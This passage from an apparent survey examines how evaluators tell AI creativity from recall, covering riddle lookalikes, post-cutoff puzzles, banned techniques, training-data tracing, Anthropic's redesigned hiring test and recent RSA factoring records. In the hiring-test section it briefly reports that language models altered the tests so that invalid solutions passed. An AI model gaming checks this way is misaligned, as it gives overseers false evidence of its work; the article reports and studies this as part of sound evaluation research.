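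| Solver | Genuine riddles solved | Lookalikes solved | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
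| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The models scored higher than people on the genuine riddles but lower on the lookalikes. In about nine out of ten wrong answers to lookalikes, the model had looked for a trick. Harsh marking doesn't explain the low scores, because the graders accepted far-fetched answers if they were logically valid, including one in which a horse called Sunday leaves on a Monday.

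Memory explains part of the pattern. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the lookalikes. A memorized answer does little harm if the model checks whether it fits the question. Contamination therefore shows only that a model could have recalled an answer.

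### What an altered puzzle can show

The scores on genuine riddles are weak evidence of whether people or models are better at inventing answers. The researchers dropped eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but they kept the models' answers to riddles that the models could recite.

The lookalikes are a fairer comparison, but they can mislead people too. In one, the question is how a boat filled with people can have more than one person on board. A person hearing that would suspect a trick. People looked for a trick in about 12% of the lookalikes and got roughly a fifth of them wrong. Without these human scores, an evaluator could mistake a badly worded question for a weakness in the model.

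Fascendini and colleagues discuss the objection that expecting a trick is sensible, since most text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that the models still failed to judge whether the question needed a trick. Their reply is convincing on the question of creativity, because even a reasonable guess based on a question's form is not an answer worked out from its content.

If a model solves the original riddle but fails the altered version, it probably recalled the first answer. Solving both shows that it read the question carefully, but not that it was inventive, because the altered version needs only a literal answer.

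An altered puzzle has to remain difficult to test more than careful reading. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) uses 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions, which need the same kind of reasoning but have different details and solutions. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often confidently gave the remembered solution even though it no longer fitted. Solving an altered version is better evidence of reasoning, but a known technique may still be enough, as simulation was for the locker puzzle with only odd-numbered walkers.

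Wording alone may also trigger recall. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models try to rebuild memorized code templates when a problem is in the format of a programming contest. To prevent this, the researchers remove the programming terms and retell the problem as a story. They use the stories to train models, but an evaluator could also test a model on both versions and compare its scores. If people found the two versions equally hard, a lower score on the story would suggest that the contest format had been helping the model.

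### Puzzles that appeared after training

Evaluators can also use unaltered puzzles that people wrote after a model's training data ends. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, collected 23,777 dated puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post riddles, ciphers and logic problems and mark the correct answer. The researchers tested nine models without tools on 255 text puzzles, including 56 from May and June 2026.

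The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 74.8% overall. The table compares the scores on the oldest and newest puzzles.

| Model | End of training data, according to its developer | Puzzles from 2020 or earlier | Puzzles from May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Before May 2026 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before May 2026 | 63.6% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Before May 2026 | 63.6% | 53.5% |
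| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before May 2026 | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Before May 2026 | 54.9% | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before May 2026 | 29.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% |

Every model did worse on the new puzzles. The models may have remembered some of the old ones, or the new puzzles may be harder. Sharma, Li and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

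If memory caused the drop, it should be smaller for the models in the last three rows, whose training data could include the new puzzles. Instead, those three models lost an average of 15 points and the other six lost about 11. This is only weak evidence that the new puzzles are harder, because each model's drop has a standard error of about 8 points and a model with a June cutoff may not have seen a puzzle from May. It would help to know how often people solve the old and new puzzles.

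The researchers also checked for recall using 100 puzzles that include a picture. They hid the picture, so a correct answer might mean that the model remembered the puzzle. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 28.1% of them, compared with 64.5% when it could see the picture. But without pictures, it did at least as well on puzzles from after its cutoff (31.6%) as on puzzles from 2020 or earlier (25.5%), so it had probably found enough information in the text.

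A correct answer to a new puzzle is good evidence that the model did not recall the answer from a page about that puzzle, though it may have recalled an older puzzle that the author reworked. A correct answer doesn't show whether the technique was new. A wrong answer may mean only that the puzzle was hard.

### Banning the obvious technique

An evaluator can also make a familiar technique unavailable. Lu and colleagues, who counted the unusual techniques in models' programs, used a procedure called denial prompting to push models away from their first idea:

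1. GPT-4 writes a program that is meant to solve a problem.
2. GPT-4 then identifies the techniques in the program, using a fixed list that includes "for loop", "recursion" and "sorting".
3. The software picks one of these techniques at random and adds an instruction not to use it.
4. GPT-4 tries again under the new rule, and the process repeats until the problem has up to five bans.

The researchers applied this to 199 of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. They then gave eight models the problems and their bans.

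Their NeoGauge score combines correctness with novelty. For a given number of bans, it is the average over all problems of

C × F × (number of new techniques ÷ number of techniques used),

where C is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't, and F is 1 if the program contains no banned technique and 0 if it does. New techniques are those missing from the sample of 30 human solutions.

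For example, one problem asks for the longest run of zeros in a list of zeros and ones. The table shows what GPT-4 did.

| Banned | Techniques GPT-4 used | Correct (C) | Obeyed the bans (F) | Share of new techniques | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | For loop, if statement | 1 | 1 | 0/2 | 0 |
| For loop | Recursion, if statement, for loop | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| For loop, recursion | While loop, if statement | 0 | 1 | 0/2 | 0 |

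The first program worked but was ordinary. The second contained recursion, which none of the 30 people had used, but it broke the ban and gave wrong answers. The third obeyed both bans but also gave wrong answers.

A Python programmer could satisfy both bans with one line, where `a` is the list:

```
print(max(map(len, "".join(map(str, a)).split("1"))))
```

This joins the digits into a string, cuts the string at every 1 and prints the length of the longest piece. It is a neat solution, but experienced programmers split strings all the time. The list of techniques has no entry for splitting strings, so GPT-4 would probably label it "misc" (miscellaneous). The score would then depend on whether GPT-4 had given any human solution the same label.

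The results below are from GPT-4 in the first version of the study, published in July 2024, so they are now of historical interest.

| Number of bans | Correct and obeyed the bans | Average share of new techniques | NeoGauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

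As the bans accumulated, GPT-4's programs became more unusual and stopped working. The score multiplies novelty by correctness because it is easy to write an unusual program that fails.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models were far less creative than people. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the researchers had selected only correct human solutions. They also counted how many of these existing solutions happened to obey the bans, rather than asking people to work under them.

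### Old ideas under new names

In another Codeforces problem, a solver can get around a ban without a new idea. The task is to pair up an even number of integers as the coordinates of points, so that the shortest path through all the points is as short as possible. The usual solution sorts the numbers, then uses the smaller half as x-coordinates and the larger half as y-coordinates.

Denial prompting banned `for` loops, `if` statements, `while` loops, sorting and tuples (fixed groups of values), in that order. Most of these bans only make the program awkward to write. The ban on sorting seems more serious, because the solution depends on having the numbers in order. But a programmer could still get them in order with a heap, a data structure that returns the smallest remaining number each time. Heaps are listed separately from sorting, so the program would obey the ban. It might earn points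 for novelty, although the insight is the same and computer science students routinely learn about heaps.

Passing this test therefore shows that a model knows a second way to write a solution or can work one out. It doesn't show that the second way is new to the model, let alone to the world. *CreativityPrism* (2025), which reuses the problems and the scoring method, nevertheless describes the measure as counting techniques that no human has used before.

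Failure is also ambiguous, because a model may be unable to produce an alternative, or it may be able to but fail to apply the ban. GPT-4 followed all five bans only 14.4% of the time. Denial prompting also does not check whether a reasonable solution remains under the bans.

### Bans for newer models

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added such a check. One model bans a particular choice in the previous program, and another has to find a working program that obeys all the bans so far. If it fails after a few attempts, the researchers discard the last ban. This produced 551 problems that at least one model had solved.

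To measure novelty, they compare a program written under the bans with one written without them:

novelty = (1 − similarity in meaning) + (1 − share of four-character strings in common).

A neural network trained on code estimates the similarity in meaning. As with NeoGauge, a program that fails its tests gets no credit for novelty.

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model Wang and colleagues tested, solved fewer than 60% of the problems on its first attempt. This result can't be compared directly with GPT-4's results in 2024, because Wang and colleagues started from harder problems. Some problems are also faulty. Three experts checked samples from the benchmark, which includes a second set about combining ideas, and judged 89.1% of them valid.

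Turning on a reasoning mode helped models considerably when techniques were banned, but hardly at all on the second set. This makes sense if working under a ban mainly means looking for another method and checking that it works.

Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The larger models wrote correct programs more often, but their programs differed less from the baseline. The researchers suggest that larger models follow common patterns in their training data more closely. But the average novelty includes programs that don't work, so the smaller models may have seemed more original partly because they made more mistakes.

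The formula also doesn't distinguish a new idea from a new way of writing an old one. For example, replacing sorting with a heap would change much of the code, though both are standard techniques. Experts' rankings of creativity agreed fairly well with the automatic ones (a correlation of 0.78), so the score captures something people recognize. But it measures distance from one ordinary program, not from all of the model's training data.

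### Was this text in the training data?

Altering puzzles or forbidding certain techniques gives only indirect evidence about what was in a model's training data. Companies rarely publish this data, so researchers have developed statistical tests, called membership inference, to estimate whether it included a particular text.

If a model can continue a riddle word for word, the riddle was almost certainly in its training data, but failing this recitation test doesn't rule that out. Qwen3.5 recited only one riddle almost exactly, yet it closely paraphrased many others.

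Another method, Min-K, tests whether a text was in a model's training data without requiring the model to recite it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. An evaluator runs a text through the model, records the probability of each token, and averages the logarithms of the lowest K percent. The method uses the least likely tokens because a model can predict most of an ordinary sentence even if it wasn't trained on it. Surprising words are harder to predict unless the model was trained on the text.

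Suppose two programs have ten tokens each and K is 20, so the score uses the two least likely tokens. In the first program, their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a score of about −1.4. In the second, they are 0.02 and 0.01, which gives about −4.3. With a threshold of −2.5, the evaluator would conclude that the model had probably seen the first program and not the second.

Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, applied the Min-K test to solutions for 81 contest problems, using six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. According to the test, most lines of code had a better than even chance of being in the training data. The researchers conclude that the models had probably seen much of this code or something close to it.

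This may well be true, but the test is poor evidence for it. The models wrote the programs themselves, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own writing even when the text is new. Many lines of code are also conventional, so a model would assign high probability to `n = int(input())` in a contest program whether or not it had seen that program.

The paper also seems to contain a mistake. Baggio and colleagues explain that text from the training data gets higher probabilities, but their printed procedure labels a program with a high score as *unseen*. If their software follows that procedure, the result means the opposite of what they say.

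The paper calls its method evidence of exposure rather than definitive proof of copying. It adds that a model may have seen pieces of a solution without connecting them to the problem. The six models solved an average of only 17.9% of the problems without help, so familiar code was often not enough to solve them.

A more convincing study would use human-written programs from before and after a model's training cutoff, matched for length and style. Even then, a positive result would show only that the model had been trained on a similar text, not that it had copied it. A negative result would not rule out that the model had learned the same method from a textbook or from a program in another language.

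### Which texts influenced the answer?

Influence functions address a more useful question: which training texts made the model more likely to give this answer? The direct way to find out would be to remove one text, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every text would be impossibly expensive, so researchers estimate the effect with a formula:

influence of text z on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

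L is the model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, and researchers can only approximate H for a large model.

The basic idea is easier to see in a model with two parameters if we leave out H. If the gradient for the answer is (3, 0), a text with gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, while a text with gradient (0, 4) scores 0. Training on the first text also makes the answer more likely, and training on the second has no effect on the answer's likelihood.

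Ruis and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked a sample of training documents by their influence on the models' answers. The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer. Those for mathematical reasoning questions usually didn't, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code.

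If this is right, the models were mostly applying known techniques to new numbers, not recalling answers. That would be evidence against the view that language models only repeat stored solutions, but also against crediting them with inventing the methods.

### Testing the tracing method

The conclusion depends on whether the ranking finds the texts that a model learned from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by controlling the training data of small models. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without sentences of a certain kind. For cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

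The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences were of the right kind. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right kind every time. For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the figure was at most 35%.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were still relevant in some way. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". The top-ranked sentences for facts were less closely related. For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

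These results complicate the finding about procedures. A document can rank highly because it resembles the answer in form, and one worked calculation looks much like another, so some of the apparent influence of procedures might come from this resemblance. But Sindlinger and colleagues tested grammar and facts in models far smaller than those Ruis and colleagues studied, so the method may work differently for mathematics.

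*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses influence functions to trace the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to its training examples. The examples that helped most with math were mostly about math, but code examples also helped, and math examples helped with code. The study covers only the examples used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. A technique such as metaprogramming could just as easily come from the much larger body of text used in earlier training.

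### When no source turns up

A model might have learned the idea behind a program from its training data even if an evaluator searches the data and doesn't find it. The search may have covered only a sample of the data, as in the study by Ruis and colleagues. The source may also have used different words or a different programming language, which matters especially for programs in rare languages such as Brainfuck.

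A model can also learn something that no single text states. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that linked the two halves of a fact. The accuracy of the model trained on Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% on a multiple-choice test of these facts. The filters missed some sentences, and the model may have got some answers right by elimination, but it could apparently answer questions without many of the direct statements.

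Whether to call this learning or invention depends on how much the model had to add. If a model has read that heaps return the smallest number first, and that a certain problem needs its numbers in order, using a heap for that problem is only a small step, even if no document describes the combination. In Boden's terms, the program would be a modest act of combinational creativity, since it combines two known ideas.

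The strongest test would be to remove a technique from the training data, retrain the model from scratch and see whether it invents the technique. For sorting, this would mean finding every explanation, sorting program and remark that reveals the idea, then paying to train a large model. A cheaper alternative is to give an existing model a problem whose solution people discovered only after its training cutoff.

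## A hiring test redesigned until Claude failed it

An evaluator can also invent a problem, so that a model has no published solution to recall. Tristan Hume, a lead on the Anthropic team that makes the company's software run faster, has done this to hire engineers. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes three versions of a programming test. Over 1,000 applicants have taken the test since early 2024. Anthropic lets them use AI tools, as they would at work, so the test stops being useful once an applicant's best strategy is to hand the whole task to Claude.

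### Counting clock cycles

Applicants receive a slow program for a chip that exists only as a simulator written in Python, and rewrite it to run faster. The score is the number of clock cycles the rewritten program takes. A clock cycle is one tick of a chip's internal clock, and this chip can carry out a bundle of instructions on each tick. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), by a programmer who solved the test, lists what fits in a bundle: 12 operations on single numbers, 6 operations on groups of eight numbers, 2 loads from main memory, 2 stores, and 1 "flow" instruction, such as choosing between two values. Instructions in the same bundle can't use each other's results. To lower the count, an applicant has to cut instructions or fit more of them into each bundle.

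The program sends 256 numbers down a tree in which each node holds a random value and branches to two nodes below it. At each node, the program combines the number with the node's value and scrambles the result. The number then moves left if the result is even and right if it is odd. After the eleventh level, the number returns to the top, and it stops after 16 steps. The slowest version of the program takes 147,734 cycles.

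Applicants originally had four hours to take the test. In 2025, Hume gave it to an early copy of Claude Opus 4, which did better than almost all applicants. He found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, made it the starting point of a second version, and cut the time to two hours. Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's threshold for that version in under an hour and matched the best human score by the two-hour limit.

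### An apparent memory limit

Partway through the session, Opus 4.5 concluded that the chip could not fetch data from memory any faster, and stopped. Hume says most people reach the same conclusion. He then helped by telling the model what cycle count was possible, and after thinking for a while it found a way around the limit.

Hume doesn't describe the trick, but people who later solved the test have explained one that fits his account. The program takes each of the 256 numbers through 16 nodes, so it needs 4,096 node values. Loading them two per cycle takes 2,048 cycles.

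However, the top four levels of the tree have only 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes. The program can load those 15 values once, keep them on the chip, and pick the right one through a series of either-or choices. On the level with four nodes, it makes three choices, one within each pair of nodes and one between the two results. Every number passes through these four levels twice, so half of its 16 steps no longer need a load, and the limit falls to 1,024 cycles.

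The trick uses known techniques. Programmers routinely keep frequently used values where they can be read quickly, and hardware designers call the series of choices a multiplexer. The insight is noticing that the limit of 2,048 depends on the assumption that every visit to a node needs its own load.

Hume's number gave the model no information about trees or choices, but it showed that the model's argument for the limit was wrong. A chess puzzle caption such as "White to play and win" helps in a similar way, because in a real game nobody tells the players when there is a winning move to look for. Opus 4.5 deserves credit for finding the trick, but Hume gave it the reason to keep looking.

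We can't tell from one session how much the number mattered, since "keep going" might have worked just as well. Anthropic later ran Opus 4.5 in a harness that gave it more computing time, and it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours. Any program that takes fewer than 2,048 cycles must avoid some of the loads, so the model found a way around the limit again. Hume doesn't say whether that harness supplied a target.

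Other people's results suggest that a target alone is not enough. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Opus 4.6 on the test in two harnesses. In both, the software that scored each program apparently also reported the best known count, 1,363 cycles. One harness, OpenEvolve, used fixed rules to choose which earlier programs to build on and used the model only to write changes. It got stuck at 2,740 cycles after 363 attempts. In the other, the model decided what to inspect, test and write down, and it reached 1,350 cycles after 56 attempts. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes a similar problem with Claude Code, which stalled at about 2,700 cycles until the person using it supplied the main ideas.

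A controlled experiment could give some sessions plain encouragement, others the true cycle count, and others an impossible one. The impossible count would also show how a model behaves when it can't reach its target honestly. When Anthropic (2026) released the hiring test to the public, every first-day solution below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier.

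### Transposing the whole computation

Hume based a replacement on one of the trickiest optimizations he had done at Anthropic. The task was to transpose data (turn its rows into columns) while avoiding bank conflicts. Many chips split their memory into banks that each handle one request at a time, and a conflict occurs when several requests go to the same bank at once and some have to wait.

Opus 4.5 found an optimization that Hume hadn't thought of. Instead of working out how to transpose the data, it transposed the entire computation and rewrote the program to match. A much simpler case shows the idea. Suppose a program has to add up the columns of this table:

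```
1 2 3
4 5 6
```

It could turn the columns into rows (1 4, 2 5 and 3 6) and add up each row. Or it could add the second row to the first, position by position. Both give 5, 7 and 9, but the second doesn't move any data.

Rearranging a calculation to suit the way its data is stored is a known technique, and some compilers do it automatically. The general idea was almost certainly not new to Opus 4.5, but the model found without a hint that it applied here. Its solution also passes a version of the patent test that Simonton uses, since it was not obvious to at least one person skilled in the field.

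Hume had a good reason to overlook this approach, though, because it would not have worked on the real problem from his job and became possible only because he had simplified that problem for the test. If several engineers had tried the simplified version, their solutions would have shown how unusual the idea was. Even so, this is better evidence of creativity than the trick with the tree, because Opus 4.5 chose the approach and carried it out.

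Hume then changed the problem to rule out this approach. Opus 4.5 made progress but did not find the most efficient solution. When he gave it a larger thinking budget, it solved the problem and even used the tricks for fixing bank conflicts.

Hume later thought he had chosen the problem badly. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so there is plenty of training data about both. He had worked out his solution from first principles, while the model could draw on "a larger toolbox of experience". If he is right, Opus 4.5 used a known technique to reach a solution that had been psychologically creative for Hume.

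This is a plausible inference, but Hume reports no check of the training data. Training data also can't explain why the model failed at first and then succeeded, because it was the same model both times. It succeeded because it did more thinking, which perhaps gave it time to find the right tool or work out how to apply it.

### Puzzles with a tiny instruction set

Hume concluded that he needed a problem unlike anything in the training data, even if it no longer resembled the job. He took the idea for his puzzles from the games of Zachtronics, a studio known for programming puzzles with unusual and very restrictive instruction sets. In its game *Shenzhen I/O*, each chip holds only about ten instructions and has one or two registers, which each store a number. The aim in Hume's puzzles is to use as few instructions as possible.

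Good solutions to such games often store information in the instruction pointer, which records the instruction that the chip will carry out next. Suppose a chip must print every other number it receives, starting with the first, and returns to the top of its program after the last line. The obvious program keeps a flag, `f`, that starts at 0:

```
read x
flip f       (change 0 to 1, or 1 to 0)
skip f       (skip the next line if f is 0)
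print x
```

This takes four instructions and two registers. A shorter program needs no flag:

```
read x
print x
read x
```

The two `read x` lines are identical, but the program prints only numbers that arrive at the first one. The chip's position in the program replaces the flag, which saves one instruction and one register.

Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle of this kind that Hume tried. He wrote more puzzles, and colleagues who knew the material less well than he did could still outperform the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* states as fact that Claude fails because such tasks barely appear in its training data, but Hume's account supports this only as a guess. The puzzles may also be hard for other reasons, as with the esoteric languages. The generators that helped agents write Brainfuck would be of little use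 here, because they print very long programs and these puzzles reward short ones.

Short programs make exhaustive search possible. If a puzzle allowed 20 instructions and its shortest solution had eight lines, there would be about 26 billion programs to try. A computer testing a million per second would finish in about seven hours. Hume doesn't mention whether Opus 4.5 tried this. Solving the puzzles this way would have shown that a model can set up a search, but not that it had thought of using the instruction pointer as a flag.

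### Choosing problems because a model fails them

Hume dropped the transposition problem because Opus 4.5 solved it, and kept the new type of puzzle because Opus 4.5 failed it. This makes sense for hiring, where the aim is to find tasks on which people can still stand out. But it makes the failure harder to interpret, because he would have kept looking if the model had succeeded.

Selecting problems in this way can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 puzzles on any attempt, it would probably solve about ten. If the designer then throws those out, the model has scored zero on the ten that remain, but it would probably solve about five of them on a second attempt.

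Hume's puzzles are less vulnerable to this than the imaginary ones, because he wrote most of them after the first failure and then compared the model with people. But he doesn't report how many attempts Opus 4.5 had or whether it had the larger thinking budget that had been enough to solve the transposition problem. The puzzles are private, so outsiders can't check.

Few of the other cases compare a model with this many people, or have a designer who knew the intended solutions well enough to recognize an unexpected one. However, the applicant with the best two-hour score had used Claude 4 heavily, and Opus 4.5 matched that score only after Hume's hint. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model had outscored every applicant, a result that came from running many attempts and selecting the best. The company also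 said that without a time limit the model had matched the best applicant ever. But Hume writes that the fastest human solution is substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. Anthropic may have meant the best applicant within two hours.

### Newer models on the released test

Anthropic published the original test so that anyone could try it without a time limit. The table combines Anthropic's figures with those of Qu and colleagues and two other sources. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes a long session with GPT-5.4, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists single runs by newer models.

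| Solver | Time or attempts | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best applicant | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in a harness | 1,579 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 2 hours | 1,523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |
| GPT-5.4 | Later in the same session | 1,347 |
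| Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 596 attempts | 1,103 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Fable 5 may have beaten the best human solution, but Anthropic has not revealed that solution's score. People were close to 1,000 cycles early on. The programmer who listed the chip's slots reached 1,218 in February 2026, and *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, written about two weeks after the test came out, says it is possible to get below 1,000.

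These low counts are weak evidence of new ideas. The released files list Anthropic's results down to 1,363 cycles, so a model that reads them gets the same kind of hint Hume gave. The person who ran GPT-5.4 told it not to stop until it got below 1,000 cycles. Programmers have also published the trick with the top of the tree. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came out too soon afterward to have learned much from those explanations, but Fable 5 may have learned from them.

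Once a solver has the trick, most of the remaining work is fitting thousands of instructions into the chip's slots, which *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* describes as a search through a vast space. Qu and colleagues reproduce an agent's note about a "breakthrough" that saved six cycles by moving some operations from busy slots to idle ones. The programmer who reached 1,218 cycles used the same method. The blogger Baidya quotes the programmer George Hotz as saying that a "fairly generic" extension of tinygrad, his machine-learning software, reached 1,340 cycles, so known compiler methods were enough to beat Opus 4.5's best result.

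As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a newer model's results on the replacement puzzles. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that Felix Rieseberg, another Anthropic manager, gave up coding interviews in October, but that doesn't show that Hume's puzzles have stopped working. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and Fable 5's program for the original test needed 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best, so the old failure is weak evidence about current models. Anthropic could test current models on the same puzzles and on new ones that nobody has already tried on a model.

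## New results from old and new methods in ciphers, factoring and mathematics

A model that solves a problem nobody had solved before may still have used a method that is decades old.

### Factoring a 260-digit number

RSA encryption works because computers can multiply two large prime numbers quickly, but recovering the primes from the product takes a huge amount of computation. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number on the list. The previous record, RSA-250, was factored in 2020.

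Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* covered Lu's result before he had explained his method. Anyone could check the factor by division, but that didn't show how Lu had found it, and he mentioned only "good old paper and pencil". The article reported that he had seemingly used no AI, and presumed that he had tried primes at random. Random guessing could not have worked, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

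Lu published a technical account six days later, and kjfriedo summarized it for the Czech technology site Root.cz in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu had used a method called the general number field sieve, with help from Cognition's Devin coding agents.

A small example gives the basic idea. To factor 1649, look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. The squares of numbers just above its square root leave small remainders:

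- 41² leaves 32, which is 2⁵.
- 42² leaves 115, which is 5 × 23.
- 43² leaves 200, which is 2³ × 5².

None of these remainders is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80² when divided by 1649. Since 41 × 43 leaves remainder 114, 1649 must divide 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. The number 34 shares the factor 17 with 1649, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

The number field sieve follows a similar plan but uses more advanced algebra to find small remainders. *Large-scale computations for PKC* (Thomé, 2024) lists five stages. Polynomial selection sets up the algebra. Sieving, which takes the most computation, collects useful equations like those for 41 and 43. Filtering removes duplicates and equations that can't be used, such as the one for 42, whose factor of 23 appears in no other equation. Linear algebra finds which equations to multiply together, and a final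 square root step gives the factors.

For RSA-260, sieving produced about 13.85 billion equations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. The linear algebra used a table of about 656 million rows. The whole calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), including 3,813 for sieving. Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000.

The method and most of the software were old. *The Number Field Sieve*, a set of lecture slides, dates the general version of the sieve to 1990–1993. It dates the start of work on CADO-NFS, the free program that Lu adapted, to 2007. The team that set the 2020 record used the same program, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. Lu moved the slowest stages to graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. The agents helped write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organize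 the runs. Lu estimates this made sieving about ten times cheaper in practice than the best publicly known approach.

The record lasted 16 days, until Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, on September 19. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, credits Claude and prints the two factors, but doesn't describe the method. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that the processors would otherwise have been idle. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's factoring records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

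Known techniques would probably have been enough for both records, given enough computing time. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". The factors therefore provide almost no evidence of a new idea about factoring.

The tenfold saving is better evidence of ingenuity, but Lu and the agents share the credit for it. Lu picked a number to factor and had a proven algorithm and a working program to start from. An evaluator could compare the agents' code with earlier attempts to run the sieve on graphics processors, or give the same job to engineers without agents.

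A cheaper attack can also be a new method, even if it produces no new factor. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures that rely on 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2048 bits, the usual minimum today, remain secure. The attacks would be stronger evidence of creativity than either record if the agents thought of them, but the cryptographers may have supplied some of the main ideas.

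### A letter to one of Napoleon's marshals

In 1809, Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent a coded letter to Marshal Marmont. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra one image of the letter and one prompt, and the model decoded it in six hours. The image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal, so the model had to transcribe the marks before it could break the code. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that different specialists normally do these two jobs.

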